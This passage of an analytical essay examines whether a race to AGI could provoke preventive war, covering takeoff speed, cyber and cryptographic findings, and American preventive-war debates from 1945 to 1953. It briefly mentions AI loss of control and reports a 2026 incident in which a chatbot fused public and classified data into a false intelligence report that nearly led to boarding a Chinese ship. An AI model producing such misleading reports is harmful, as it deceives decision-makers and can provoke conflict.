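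Time is a more serious difficulty for Fearon. A state might need years to build new submarines or rewire its nuclear command, and a sudden leap in a rival's AI could leave it exposed until it finished. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken deterrence as forces now stand, and that the rush to restore it could be dangerous. A government might, for example, program its missiles to need no contact after launch. He guesses that a deliberate first strike would remain unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A government that did not yet know whether its countermeasures would work could also launch a preventive attack on its rival's AI programme during this period.

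Fearon's argument also covers only some of the things states fight over. It gives good reason to think that a nuclear power could avoid conquest, but in his earlier account of the Gulf War, the United States fought over oil and leverage while facing no threat of invasion. AGI could still change who wins disputes over trade, allies or territory. Fearon compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. A state with better AI would not automatically win, especially if its opponent cared more about what was at stake. But he allows that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital.

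### The limits of intelligence and speed in war

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those that do sometimes fight wars without using them. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects AGI to bring real but limited advantages even in these conventional wars.

Armies try to be unpredictable, which limits how much superior intelligence can help. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker tosses a coin, even the cleverest defender will guard the correct road only half the time, the same as a defender who also tosses a coin. Weisiger gives the example of the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. Had French and British generals understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off the German army and surrounded it.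 An AGI might have found the best strategy for either side, but that strategy would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects that an AGI new to war would have blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for.

Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and even simple nets. Weapons are destroyed so quickly on a modern battlefield that an army run by AGI would depend on how fast its factories could replace them. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect might be a more efficient arms industry. He also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground.

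Winning battles may not bring political control either. Weisiger points out that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that AI propaganda could do much better, since no wording would persuade people to act against their core interests, and people who suspected that an AI wrote a message might resist it more strongly.

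These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring an easy victory, but the evidence comes from wars in which people on both sides adapted at roughly the same pace. If one side's AI could do a year of weapons research in a month, the other side's countermeasures might each arrive too late, at least until factories limited how quickly new weapons could be built. Ruling a country is also harder than disarming it, so American failures in Afghanistan would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent.

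### Turning AGI into power

Stokes's report for CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. The first three largely overlap with Mueller's list. The other two add ways AGI could weaken its owner. An AI that escaped control might do much of its damage at home, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society so that it does not erode social cohesion.

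Stokes also argues that neither country would become dominant simply by building AGI. The government or its companies would have to use the AI for particular valuable tasks, and the AI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not be workable in some cases. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise in war only if armed forces had built its applications into their capabilities.

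Fearon points out that if an AGI designed a brilliant swarm of drones, someone would still have to build the factories, change the production lines and work out how military units should use the weapon. The people making these decisions would disagree about many of them. The resulting delay would give rivals time to copy the technology or prepare a defence. The delay would probably be much shorter for cyber weapons, which need no factories.

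### Cyber tools and superintelligence

The claims about AGI depend on very different levels of AI capability. The table gives a rough judgement for each claim, based on the arguments above and on what AI could do in late 2026.

| Claimed advantage | AI it would probably need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into many ordinary and government networks | Models like the best of 2026 | Defenders have AI too |
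| Briefly disabling an enemy's military communications | Much better cyber tools | Air gaps and backup systems |
| Outproducing every rival | AGI, with many robots and factories | The time needed to build them |
| Removing the threat of nuclear retaliation | Superintelligence, if it is possible at all | Hidden weapons and no way to test the plan |
| Controlling a rival's politics | Superintelligence, if it is possible at all | People's interests and their distrust |

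The more modest cyber claims already have a good deal of evidence behind them. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all the classified systems in a test. No government agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The same month, intelligence agencies jointly warned about AI-driven cyberattacks. Gizmodo reported that they also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, because it can detect vulnerabilities earlier and speed up responses to attacks.

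AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

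A more serious announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the American government, and they have not published their methods or named the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the American government's newer standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

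These findings show that AI well short of superintelligence can discover flaws in systems that governments and banks rely on, and how an AI lead could become useful power almost at once. A state that kept such a discovery to itself might read its rivals' secrets, including messages it had recorded years before. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It added that the cryptography in some hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. Some of the advantage could therefore last after the flaw became known.

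But a monopoly on such discoveries would be hard to keep. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they noted in a joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Once a government knows about the weaknesses, it can begin changing its systems, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

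Reading an enemy's messages would also not be enough to disarm it. Decrypted orders might help an attacker find one submarine, but the attacker would still have to find and sink all the others. Fearon suggests that states could protect their nuclear communications by combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. The December findings are a reason to rely less on the encryption. The paper codes could still be safe, because no mathematical discovery can break a code that is truly random, matches the message in length, is used only once, and is kept secret by both sides.

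A Chinese official who read the announcement would know that American companies had found something serious, that Washington had learned of it early, and that the details were secret. An official who already worried about American AI finding China's missiles might greatly overestimate what the United States had gained. The companies have good reasons to withhold their methods, but the secrecy makes it harder for Washington to prove that official wrong.

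## How the speed of AI progress opens and closes chances to attack

An official in Beijing convinced that American companies were close to AGI would still have to judge whether an attack could come in time. An attack can stop a rival only during a limited window, which opens at the first visible sign of a breakthrough. The window closes when an attack can no longer undo the breakthrough, perhaps because the rival has copied the model weights to many secret sites or used its new AI to build better defences.

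Before the window closes, analysts must notice the sign and persuade their superiors that it is real. Leaders must then decide to attack, and the armed forces or intelligence services must prepare the attack and carry it out in the time that remains.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Suppose a state needs two months to detect a rival's breakthrough, one to decide whether to attack and three to carry out the attack, for a total of six months. Suppose also that the first sign appears when the takeoff begins, and that an attack can undo the breakthrough until the takeoff ends.

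If the takeoff lasts 24 months, the government has 18 months to spare. Its leaders hear of the breakthrough after two months and do not have to start deciding whether to attack until month 20. Meanwhile, they can look for better evidence, negotiate with the rival or wait to see whether its progress stalls.

If the takeoff lasts three months, the attack is ready three months too late. The government could attack in time only if it responded much faster or started before any sign of a breakthrough, based on a forecast. It could keep a strike plan ready so that execution took days, but detection and decision would still take the whole three months. To save more time, leaders would have to agree in advance on which sign would trigger the attack, and a false alarm could then set it off. A very fast takeoff could therefore still lead to an attack, but it may happen earlier, when the evidence is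 weaker.

Secrecy, like speed, can deny rivals the chance to attack. If the leading state hid a 24-month takeoff for the first 20 months, its rivals would have only four months to act, less than the six they need.

Speed also affects the motive to attack. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, AGI raises a rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.8, and the rival's concessions can offset a rise of only about 0.04 in the first year. Negotiating more often would not help much, because a concession that lasts a month is worth about a twelfth of one that lasts a year. The table spreads the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 evenly over takeoffs of different lengths.

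| Length of takeoff | Rise in the first year | Could concessions offset it? | Time to spare after a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.40 | No | None (three months too late) |
| 24 months | 0.20 | No | 18 months |
| 10 years | 0.04 | Yes | 9 years and 6 months |

A faster takeoff shifts the balance of power more each year, which gives a rival a stronger motive to attack but less time to do it. The most dangerous takeoffs in this model are long enough for an attack but too short for bargaining. With these figures, they last from six months to most of a decade. The takeoff in *AI 2027*, which lasts less than a year, falls near the short end. But the range depends on how much AGI changes the odds of winning a war. If nuclear weapons keep those odds from changing much, as Fearon expects, even a sudden takeoff would give a rival little reason to fight.

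Leaders may also tolerate a project for years and attack only when it seems nearly finished. In a 2016 model by Bas and Coe, a strong state watches a weaker one develop new weapons and receives unreliable signals about its progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the strong state's estimate of the time left predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. A government that correctly identified a rival's aim but misjudged the completion date by a year could therefore attack needlessly early or miss its chance.

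*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI, participants' advice to the American government also depended on how long they thought it had to act. That judgement depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first state to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures take time, but they also give people a chance to notice that the evidence is weak.

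### Long leads, short leads and near ties

How much a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A state with a six-month lead would finish a three-month takeoff before its rival began, but in a 24-month takeoff the rival would be three-quarters of the way through when the leader finished. IAPS similarly argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because the gap in capabilities is what counts. If China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power.

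The follower has the most to fear when the leader is far ahead. It cannot expect to win by working harder, so sabotage or an attack may look like the only way to avoid lasting inferiority. The leader could slow down, admit inspectors or share some of the benefits and still be ahead. But it has little need to do any of these things, and the follower cannot know what it will choose.

With a short lead, the follower has easier options than war, such as buying more chips, hiring better researchers or stealing the weights. The leader is in a harder position, because any monopoly on AGI will be brief and the leader must quickly decide whether to use that monopoly, protect it or let it go.

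When two states are nearly tied and both know it, neither expects a monopoly, so neither has much reason to attack. But if each suspects the other of hiding a better model, both may believe they are far behind.

Near ties carry another danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states developing a risky military technology. Each state decides how much to invest in safety, which slows its progress. The winner deploys the technology and may cause a disaster that harms both. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how decisive the race is. In their formula, a state whose lead equals half its maximum possible safety investment wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent if it is 10.

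States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, public information about capabilities makes the race safer than private information does, except when the race is highly decisive. An AGI race might well be an exception, at least if the participants believed the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

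The model covers accidents but not attacks. Proof of a long American lead might persuade China to take fewer risks with its own AI, but it could also make China more willing to fight.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American models. CNAS (2026) describes Chinese open-source models as increasingly capable. But comparisons of public models leave out those that companies have not released, and the December discoveries in cryptography came from unreleased American models. The American lead could therefore be longer than it looks from outside, and it could grow if the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic continues.

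The American lead could also shrink quickly. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because even the leading AI companies are far from ready to keep out the best state hackers. Stokes also thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough is possible and points to China's progress in robotics. The lead is probably short on present evidence, but a lead of some months would be large if takeoff lasted a year.

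### From pursuing AGI to possessing it

The CNAS report follows the competition through four phases, and the reasons to attack change from one to the next.

In the first phase, both states are pursuing AGI but neither has seen a breakthrough, so any attack would rest on a forecast. A government that wants to slow its rival can do so at much less risk by restricting exports or stealing research than by attacking. CNAS recommends that the United States use this time to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, which would help it detect a breakthrough sooner. Detection may take longer in China, where AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal for the AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

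In the second phase, one state is about to reach AGI, and its rival may think it has a last chance to prevent this. The strikes that Stokes has discussed would belong to this phase. The leading state also has a reason to hide how close it is, which makes its rival's estimate less accurate when it matters most.

In the third phase, one state has AGI and the other does not. The state without it may still have a chance to attack. But CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and a successful theft would restore the balance without bombing. Theft would also be risky, because a victim that found intruders in its network could not easily tell whether they meant to copy the weights or sabotage them. The state with AGI may also be tempted to attack to keep its monopoly.

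Both states have AGI in the fourth phase, so neither has a monopoly to protect. But if one state's AI improved much faster than the other's, the same fears could return, this time about superintelligence.

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios of preventive military action and rank war to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than war to prevent one. By that ranking, the third phase of the CNAS timeline is more dangerous than the second. This may seem odd, because the state about to lose the race appears to have more to fear than the state that has won it.

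A state trying to prevent a rival's AGI monopoly doesn't know how long it has to act, and nobody has yet demonstrated the technology. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and its window for attack lasts until the next state catches up. If it needs six months to attack, a two-year lead gives it 18 months to spare, and it could use AGI to plan the attack. It might also believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI would protect it from retaliation.

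There are reasons to doubt that the leading state would attack. It has less to fear than a state facing someone else's monopoly, and it might use AGI to stay ahead peacefully. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic weapons. In a passage quoted by Clark, Burdette and Demelash say leaders might gamble on force if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and thought they could prevent this without causing a general war. In any phase, leaders would find it hard to believe they could attack a nuclear power without causing such a war.

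### What rivals can see

All of this depends on states having some idea of how close their rivals are to AGI. The most visible evidence is compute. Brundage, writing for Kreps and colleagues, notes that few companies make advanced AI chips and that large training clusters need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. But a company can hide its control of a data centre by using one in another country, and a better algorithm can get much more out of the same chips.

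Estimates of a model's abilities are even less reliable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each expect to win a war. A secret cyberattack could add to the confusion, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems.

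A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This is a good reason for a government to hold back, but governments have gone to war on bad intelligence before.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of their evidence was already in dispute. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. A claim about mobile germ-weapon laboratories rested largely on one unreliable defector. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the Gulf War of 1991 and were anxious not to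 do so again. That month President George W. Bush warned that the United States could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by early March 2003 had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991.

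Bush believed his chance to act against Iraq would end on a date he could not know, so waiting for certainty seemed more dangerous to him than acting on poor evidence. A government watching a foreign AI company could reason in the same way, and its evidence might be worse, since inspectors know what a uranium enrichment plant looks like but have no comparable sign of AGI. However, Iraq was a weak state without nuclear weapons, and some historians think Bush's administration wanted to overthrow its government anyway. For a false estimate to lead to war with China, other causes would probably have to contribute much more.

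In 2026 another false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the intelligence report circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme to or through the Middle East.

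The ship was already in the region. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence.

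Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that it could have led to human extinction. That seems a remote possibility, since China could have responded to the boarding of a cargo ship with protests or a seizure of its own. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

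In this incident, an AI error produced bad intelligence, and the matter seemed urgent because people feared nuclear weapons, not Chinese AGI. The operation stopped only when someone took the time to check. A government that thought it had a few days to prevent a rival's breakthrough might skip that check.

### Whether faster progress makes war less likely

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take opposite views on the speed of AI progress. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and red lines. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments avoid crises by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions and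 predicting how opponents were likely to interpret a move.

Her argument works only if rivals can follow one another's progress. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and similar indicators, even if the models remain secret. She suggests tracking compute and energy use, auditing hardware and releasing some models openly. She also concedes that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not, and that AI errors could compound if officials trusted them through several steps of a decision, much as happened with the Chinese ship.

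Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners to keep up. Companies that once held finished models back for months now often describe external testing that lasts days or weeks, and three leading companies have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also expects speed to make preventive war more likely. The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and setting up ways to communicate. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, which would be too fast for rivals to do anything similar.

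Both could be right about the danger they describe. If a long, murky approach to AGI lasts five years and carries a 0.1 percent risk of war each month, the total risk is about 6 percent. If a faster approach takes one year but raises the monthly risk to 0.5 percent, the total is also about 6 percent. Moving faster makes war less likely only if the monthly risk rises by a smaller factor than the time shrinks. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison shows what Kreps and Brundage would need to establish.

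The volume's editors suggest that the answer depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. The evidence from late 2026 favours Brundage on this point. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, far longer than the AI Futures Project's latest forecast implies. Progress has sped up but is not much easier to see from outside. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's report. Kreps's remedy would require companies and governments to disclose more when they have the strongest reasons to keep their progress secret.

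## American debates on preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1953

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, and by 1947 most of them regarded it as an enemy, but they did not attack. This is the closest precedent for a state with a monopoly on AGI watching a rival catch up, and it counts against Burdette and Demelash's view that war to preserve such a monopoly is the most likely kind of preventive attack.

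### From monopoly to arms race

The American nuclear advantage in these years was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Talks on international control of atomic energy fail |
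| 1947 | 13 | 0 | Cold War hardens |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | Soviet blockade of Berlin begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | Korean War begins |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | American rearmament |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | First American thermonuclear test |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | First Soviet thermonuclear test |

The early bombs were also hard to use. They weighed around 10,000 pounds, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* notes that only large bombers could carry them. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Harry Truman that the country had no assembled bombs.

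The Soviet Union's strength was its army. The country cut its forces from about 11 million people in 1945 to fewer than 3 million in 1948, then rebuilt them to more than 5 million by the mid-1950s. The United States had only about 1.5 million people in uniform by 1947. Western intelligence counted 175 Soviet divisions, and although many were below full strength, American planners assumed they could overrun most of western Europe.

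The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. That summer the CIA had estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. A president who relied on that estimate to attack just before the Soviet programme succeeded would have scheduled the attack several years too late.

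### The people who argued for war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to use its monopoly on atomic bombs to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. In a 1947 speech he argued that the Soviet government would very probably give way if the rest of the world threatened war. If it refused, he argued, the war would come while only one side had atomic bombs, and might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin".

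Many critics have accused Russell of wanting to bomb Moscow at once. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that they ignore his condition that war should follow only if the Soviet Union refused an ultimatum. Until 1947 Russell publicly recommended a threat that he expected to succeed. He grew more doubtful after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and that May he wrote privately that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still supported the threat. Perkins is right that Russell was not simply calling for war when he expected the threat to work, but a government that issued an ultimatum with a one-in-five chance of refusal would accept a one-in-five chance of war, unless it was bluffing. Russell said in a 1959 interview that he had been prepared to fight, because nobody can make threats without being ready to have his bluff called.

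Russell proposed to solve the commitment problem by force. The Soviet Union could not convincingly promise to leave its future bombs unused, so inspectors would make sure it never built any. The United States had already proposed something similar without the threat. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, the United Nations would control nuclear industry everywhere and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, points out that the Americans would have kept their experience of making bombs. They would probably have won the race to rearm if the agreement had broken down, so Moscow had reason to distrust the American promise too.

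Some of the Americans who had built the bomb were more aggressive. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's ability to make them before that country became a threat. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, reportedly wanted to attack without delay. In its 1957 obituary, *Life* magazine quoted him as responding to a suggestion to bomb the Russians tomorrow with "why not today?" The quotation is second-hand, and his view may not have come from game theory, as he had hated communism since his youth in Hungary.

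Two officials publicly argued for preventive war in the summer of 1950, when the Soviet Union already had a few atomic bombs and American troops were fighting in Korea. One of them, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews, told an audience in Boston on 25 August that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Matthews kept his job until the following July, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

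A week after Matthews spoke, an Alabama newspaper published an interview with General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College. Anderson said that if he received the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post, and Anderson retired at the end of the year. Truman said in a radio address that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

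Anderson had been making this argument for years. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces it to Anderson's report on the bombing of Japan, which held that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy another country. Destroying that force would therefore be self-defence. *Historical Trends on Preemption* interprets Anderson's obscurity before 1950 as a sign that Americans would not listen to such ideas. But he had taught them to senior officers without losing his job, which suggests that his superiors objected more to the publicity than to the idea.

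### Preventive war in official policy

The idea reached the White House at least once during the American atomic monopoly. In 1947 a board of scientists and officers that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them. They told him the decision was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, explained that the proposal would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

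Truman did not adopt preventive war as policy, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks the memoirs make the policy of those years look more like deterrence than it was, since the military planned to win a war by destroying Soviet industry. Gentile describes the Bikini proposal as preventive war, though attacking an enemy that was about to strike would be preemptive. The board did not make clear how far an enemy's preparations would have to go before the United States could attack.

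After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* in April 1950. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a devastating surprise attack with atomic bombs. *NSC 68* considered four responses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

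Nitze's team took the case for war seriously. Its supporters said that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West, and that free countries might never mobilise fully in peacetime. The team called the second point powerful but rejected war for several reasons:

- **No quick victory.** The United States could attack effectively only with atomic bombs, and these alone would not make the Soviet government surrender.
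- **The loss of Europe.** Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and western Europe might never recover from the long war that followed.
- **Moral damage.** A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would doubt that their government had honestly tried everything else.
- **A bad peace.** Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, so the United States would struggle to create a stable order after winning it.

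The team ruled out preventive war but kept the option of preemption. It held that American forces should strike first, if they could, when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

*NSC 68* did not accept that the Soviet Union would catch up. Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that historians wrongly remember *NSC 68* as a plan for containment. Paul Nitze and Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted military strength so overwhelming that the United States could push back Soviet power without fighting. Large-scale rearmament began only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the military balance took about two years to change, by which time Truman was about to leave office.

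Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had far more bombs and was less sure that the United States should wait. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead in the arms race would, if it continued indefinitely, drive the country into either war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at "the most propitious moment". That autumn he also asked his advisers to remove a flat ban on using force against the Soviet bloc that they had included in a draft policy.

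Eisenhower was thinking aloud about a future he hoped to avoid, and he gave no order to prepare for preventive war. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed one. Trachtenberg finds that by the end of that year the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

### Why the United States did not attack

Historians disagree about how close the Americans came to preventive war. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) is the fullest study of the years before the first Soviet nuclear test. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's thesis is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* reaches the same conclusion and finds no serious American consideration of preventive war between 1945 and 1949. The Pentagon has withheld the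 name of the report's author, who is very probably Quester, so the report does not independently support his book.

Marc Trachtenberg gives the idea much more weight. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), whose title refers to the American nuclear lead, he follows the government's thinking from the Soviet test to 1954 and finds officials preoccupied with how long the lead would last. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) also follows the question past the end of the American monopoly, to 1955. Trachtenberg returned to preventive war in a later book, which four scholars discussed in Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*. Richard Betts reports that Trachtenberg once doubted how common such thinking was but changed his mind after reading the documents. Betts finds him a little too sympathetic to it and thinks he makes too little of the difference between preventive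 and preemptive war. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders who improvise under pressure are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them.

Part of this disagreement comes from the dates. The period Quester covers ends in August 1949, when the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. The United States had only 170 bombs that year but 1,169 in 1953, when the Soviet Union still had few ways to reach American cities. The American chance of winning a war was probably best in 1952 or 1953. Stopping in 1949 leaves out the years when an attack looked most practical and a president wondered in writing about launching one.

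The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack in the early years. Gentile reports that in May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon expected an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will to fight. The committee thought the attack might even unite Russians behind their government. *Historical Trends on Preemption* objects that Truman could have built more bombs, and that Japan had surrendered after two. But unlike the Soviet Union, Japan was already close to defeat in August 1945. Truman's failure to build more bombs suggests that he was not planning a preventive war, but the reason could have been money or war-weariness as easily as morality. By 1953 the United States no longer had a shortage, and it still did not attack.

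Europe remained vulnerable throughout this period. Soviet troops could have occupied America's most important allies while American bombers attacked the Soviet Union, and after 1949 the Soviet Union could also have dropped atomic bombs on London or Paris. A war to protect the West's position might have destroyed most of the West outside North America. The United States also could not easily have limited its attack to Anderson's "nests", because it had poor intelligence on where they were and could not have expected Stalin to accept their destruction without fighting back.

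The influence of moral objections is harder to measure. *NSC 68* was secret, so Nitze's team had no need to include them to impress the public. But the team wanted to persuade other officials to pay for rearmament, so it had reason to make the alternatives, including preventive war, look bad. *NSC 68* also lists the military objections first.

*Embracing the Bomb* (Cillessen 1997) cites polls in which 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic attacks on Japan. In October 1947, 70 percent wanted to keep making the bombs, though 38 percent thought their invention had been a bad thing. Cillessen finds that air force leaders saw strategic bombing as a humane way to shorten wars and assumed that an aggressor, never the United States, would be responsible for starting the next one. If many Americans felt the same way, they objected to preventive war more because it meant striking first than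 because it would kill civilians, which would not be surprising after Pearl Harbor.

American leaders also thought they had a tolerable alternative to war. The diplomat George Kennan argued that the Soviet government was more patient than Hitler's had been, and that communism would eventually decay if the West stopped it from spreading. Anyone who believed him had little reason to start a war. Trachtenberg thinks the two sides could have accepted a divided Europe fairly easily if not for their dispute over how strong West Germany should become. Most American leaders did not expect to lose western Europe or their independence once the Soviets had the bomb, provided that the United States rearmed, so they had little of the fear that drives the declining state in Fearon's model.

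The danger to Europe and the hope that containment would work probably explain most of the American restraint, since both applied throughout the period and either could have persuaded a cautious president. Quester is right that moral objections helped prevent the idea from being considered fairly under Truman. They do not seem to have decided the question for Eisenhower, at least not in September 1953.

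### Comparison with an AGI monopoly

The first state to build AGI would share some of the Truman government's problems. It would know its monopoly was temporary without knowing how long it would last. Its rival would be trying to steal its secrets, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the wartime bomb project. Some of its officials would want to issue an ultimatum while they still had the advantage, and any offer to share or limit the technology would meet the same distrust the Baruch Plan did.

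The end of an AGI monopoly would be harder to detect than the end of the American nuclear monopoly. A nuclear test spreads radioactive dust that an aircraft can collect, and after September 1949 nobody in Washington could reasonably doubt that the Soviet Union had a bomb. Training an AGI leaves no such trace, so the leading state might attack to protect a monopoly it had already lost.

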